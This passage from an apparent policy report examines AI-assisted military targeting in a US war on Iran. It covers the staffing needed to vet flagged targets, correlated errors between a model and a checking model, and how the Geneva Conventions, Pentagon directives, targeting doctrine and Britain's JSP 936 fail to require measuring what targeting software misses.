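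The number of analysts such a rule requires depends on how many targets it blocks. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. If 14% of them carried both an age flag and a map flag, as in the example above, and each took two hours to check, 12 analysts working eight-hour days could check them all. Blocking every target with an age warning would require about 60 analysts. Either team is small for a campaign of that size, but Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person before the war.

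A second objection is that a checking model may have the same blind spots as the model it checks. If each model misses 30% of the important items, both miss only 9% when their errors are independent, but 24% when the checker misses 80% of the items the first model missed. Language models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

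The most useful check depends on why the first model missed the item. If the question was too narrow, the same model may find the item when somebody asks a broader one. If a net hides a launcher from the camera, a second model will probably miss it in the same image too, so different data is more useful than a different model. For example, a school's website may identify the school even when a model fails to recognise its playground in a satellite image.

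### What the rules require in late 2026

The most relevant legal duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in its law of war manual. As Banner & Backbone notes, the manual says the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons", so the duty stays with people whatever software they use. In September 2026, the United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the status of the Minab school.

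States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances. Automatic checks arguably extend the duty to take feasible precautions in an attack, because a commander can hardly call a map search impractical when it takes seconds. But the duty applies to each attack separately and does not require a force to know its software's overall miss rate. It also does not cover a launcher that a detector overlooks, because nobody attacks that launcher.

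The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but it is a poor fit for a platform that recommends targets for people to approve. The November 2026 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had a similar gap. According to Banner & Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), the talks' working definition covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, which excludes Maven. The talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

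American targeting doctrine is more directly relevant. Under a version revised in April 2026, commanders are responsible for deciding which targets to strike, and commands should consider criteria for positively identifying them, according to Bloomberg's June report. The doctrine also calls for everyone involved in targeting to share standardised data instead of relying on local databases, but target vetting is still optional.

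The House passed its version of the annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version has not reached a floor vote, and one analyst expects the bill to slip to early 2027, Banner & Backbone reports. Both versions would force the release of the Minab report, to Congress or more widely. As reported, neither provision would require the Pentagon to measure what its software misses.

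Britain's broader rules, set out in the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), apply to AI across the armed forces, not just in weapons. They require teams to test their systems, manage risks throughout a system's life and name the people responsible. A good test under those rules could well measure recall, but JSP 936 does not specifically require teams to estimate misses by sampling what their systems discard.

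None of these rules expressly requires a force to measure its misses. Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes borrowing the "error budget" from software engineering, under which a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it understands the problem. Hudson is concerned with grave civilian harm, which outsiders can often see. An error budget for missed launchers or unread warnings would first need an estimate of the misses, because otherwise a system that lost many items unnoticed would appear to be within its budget.
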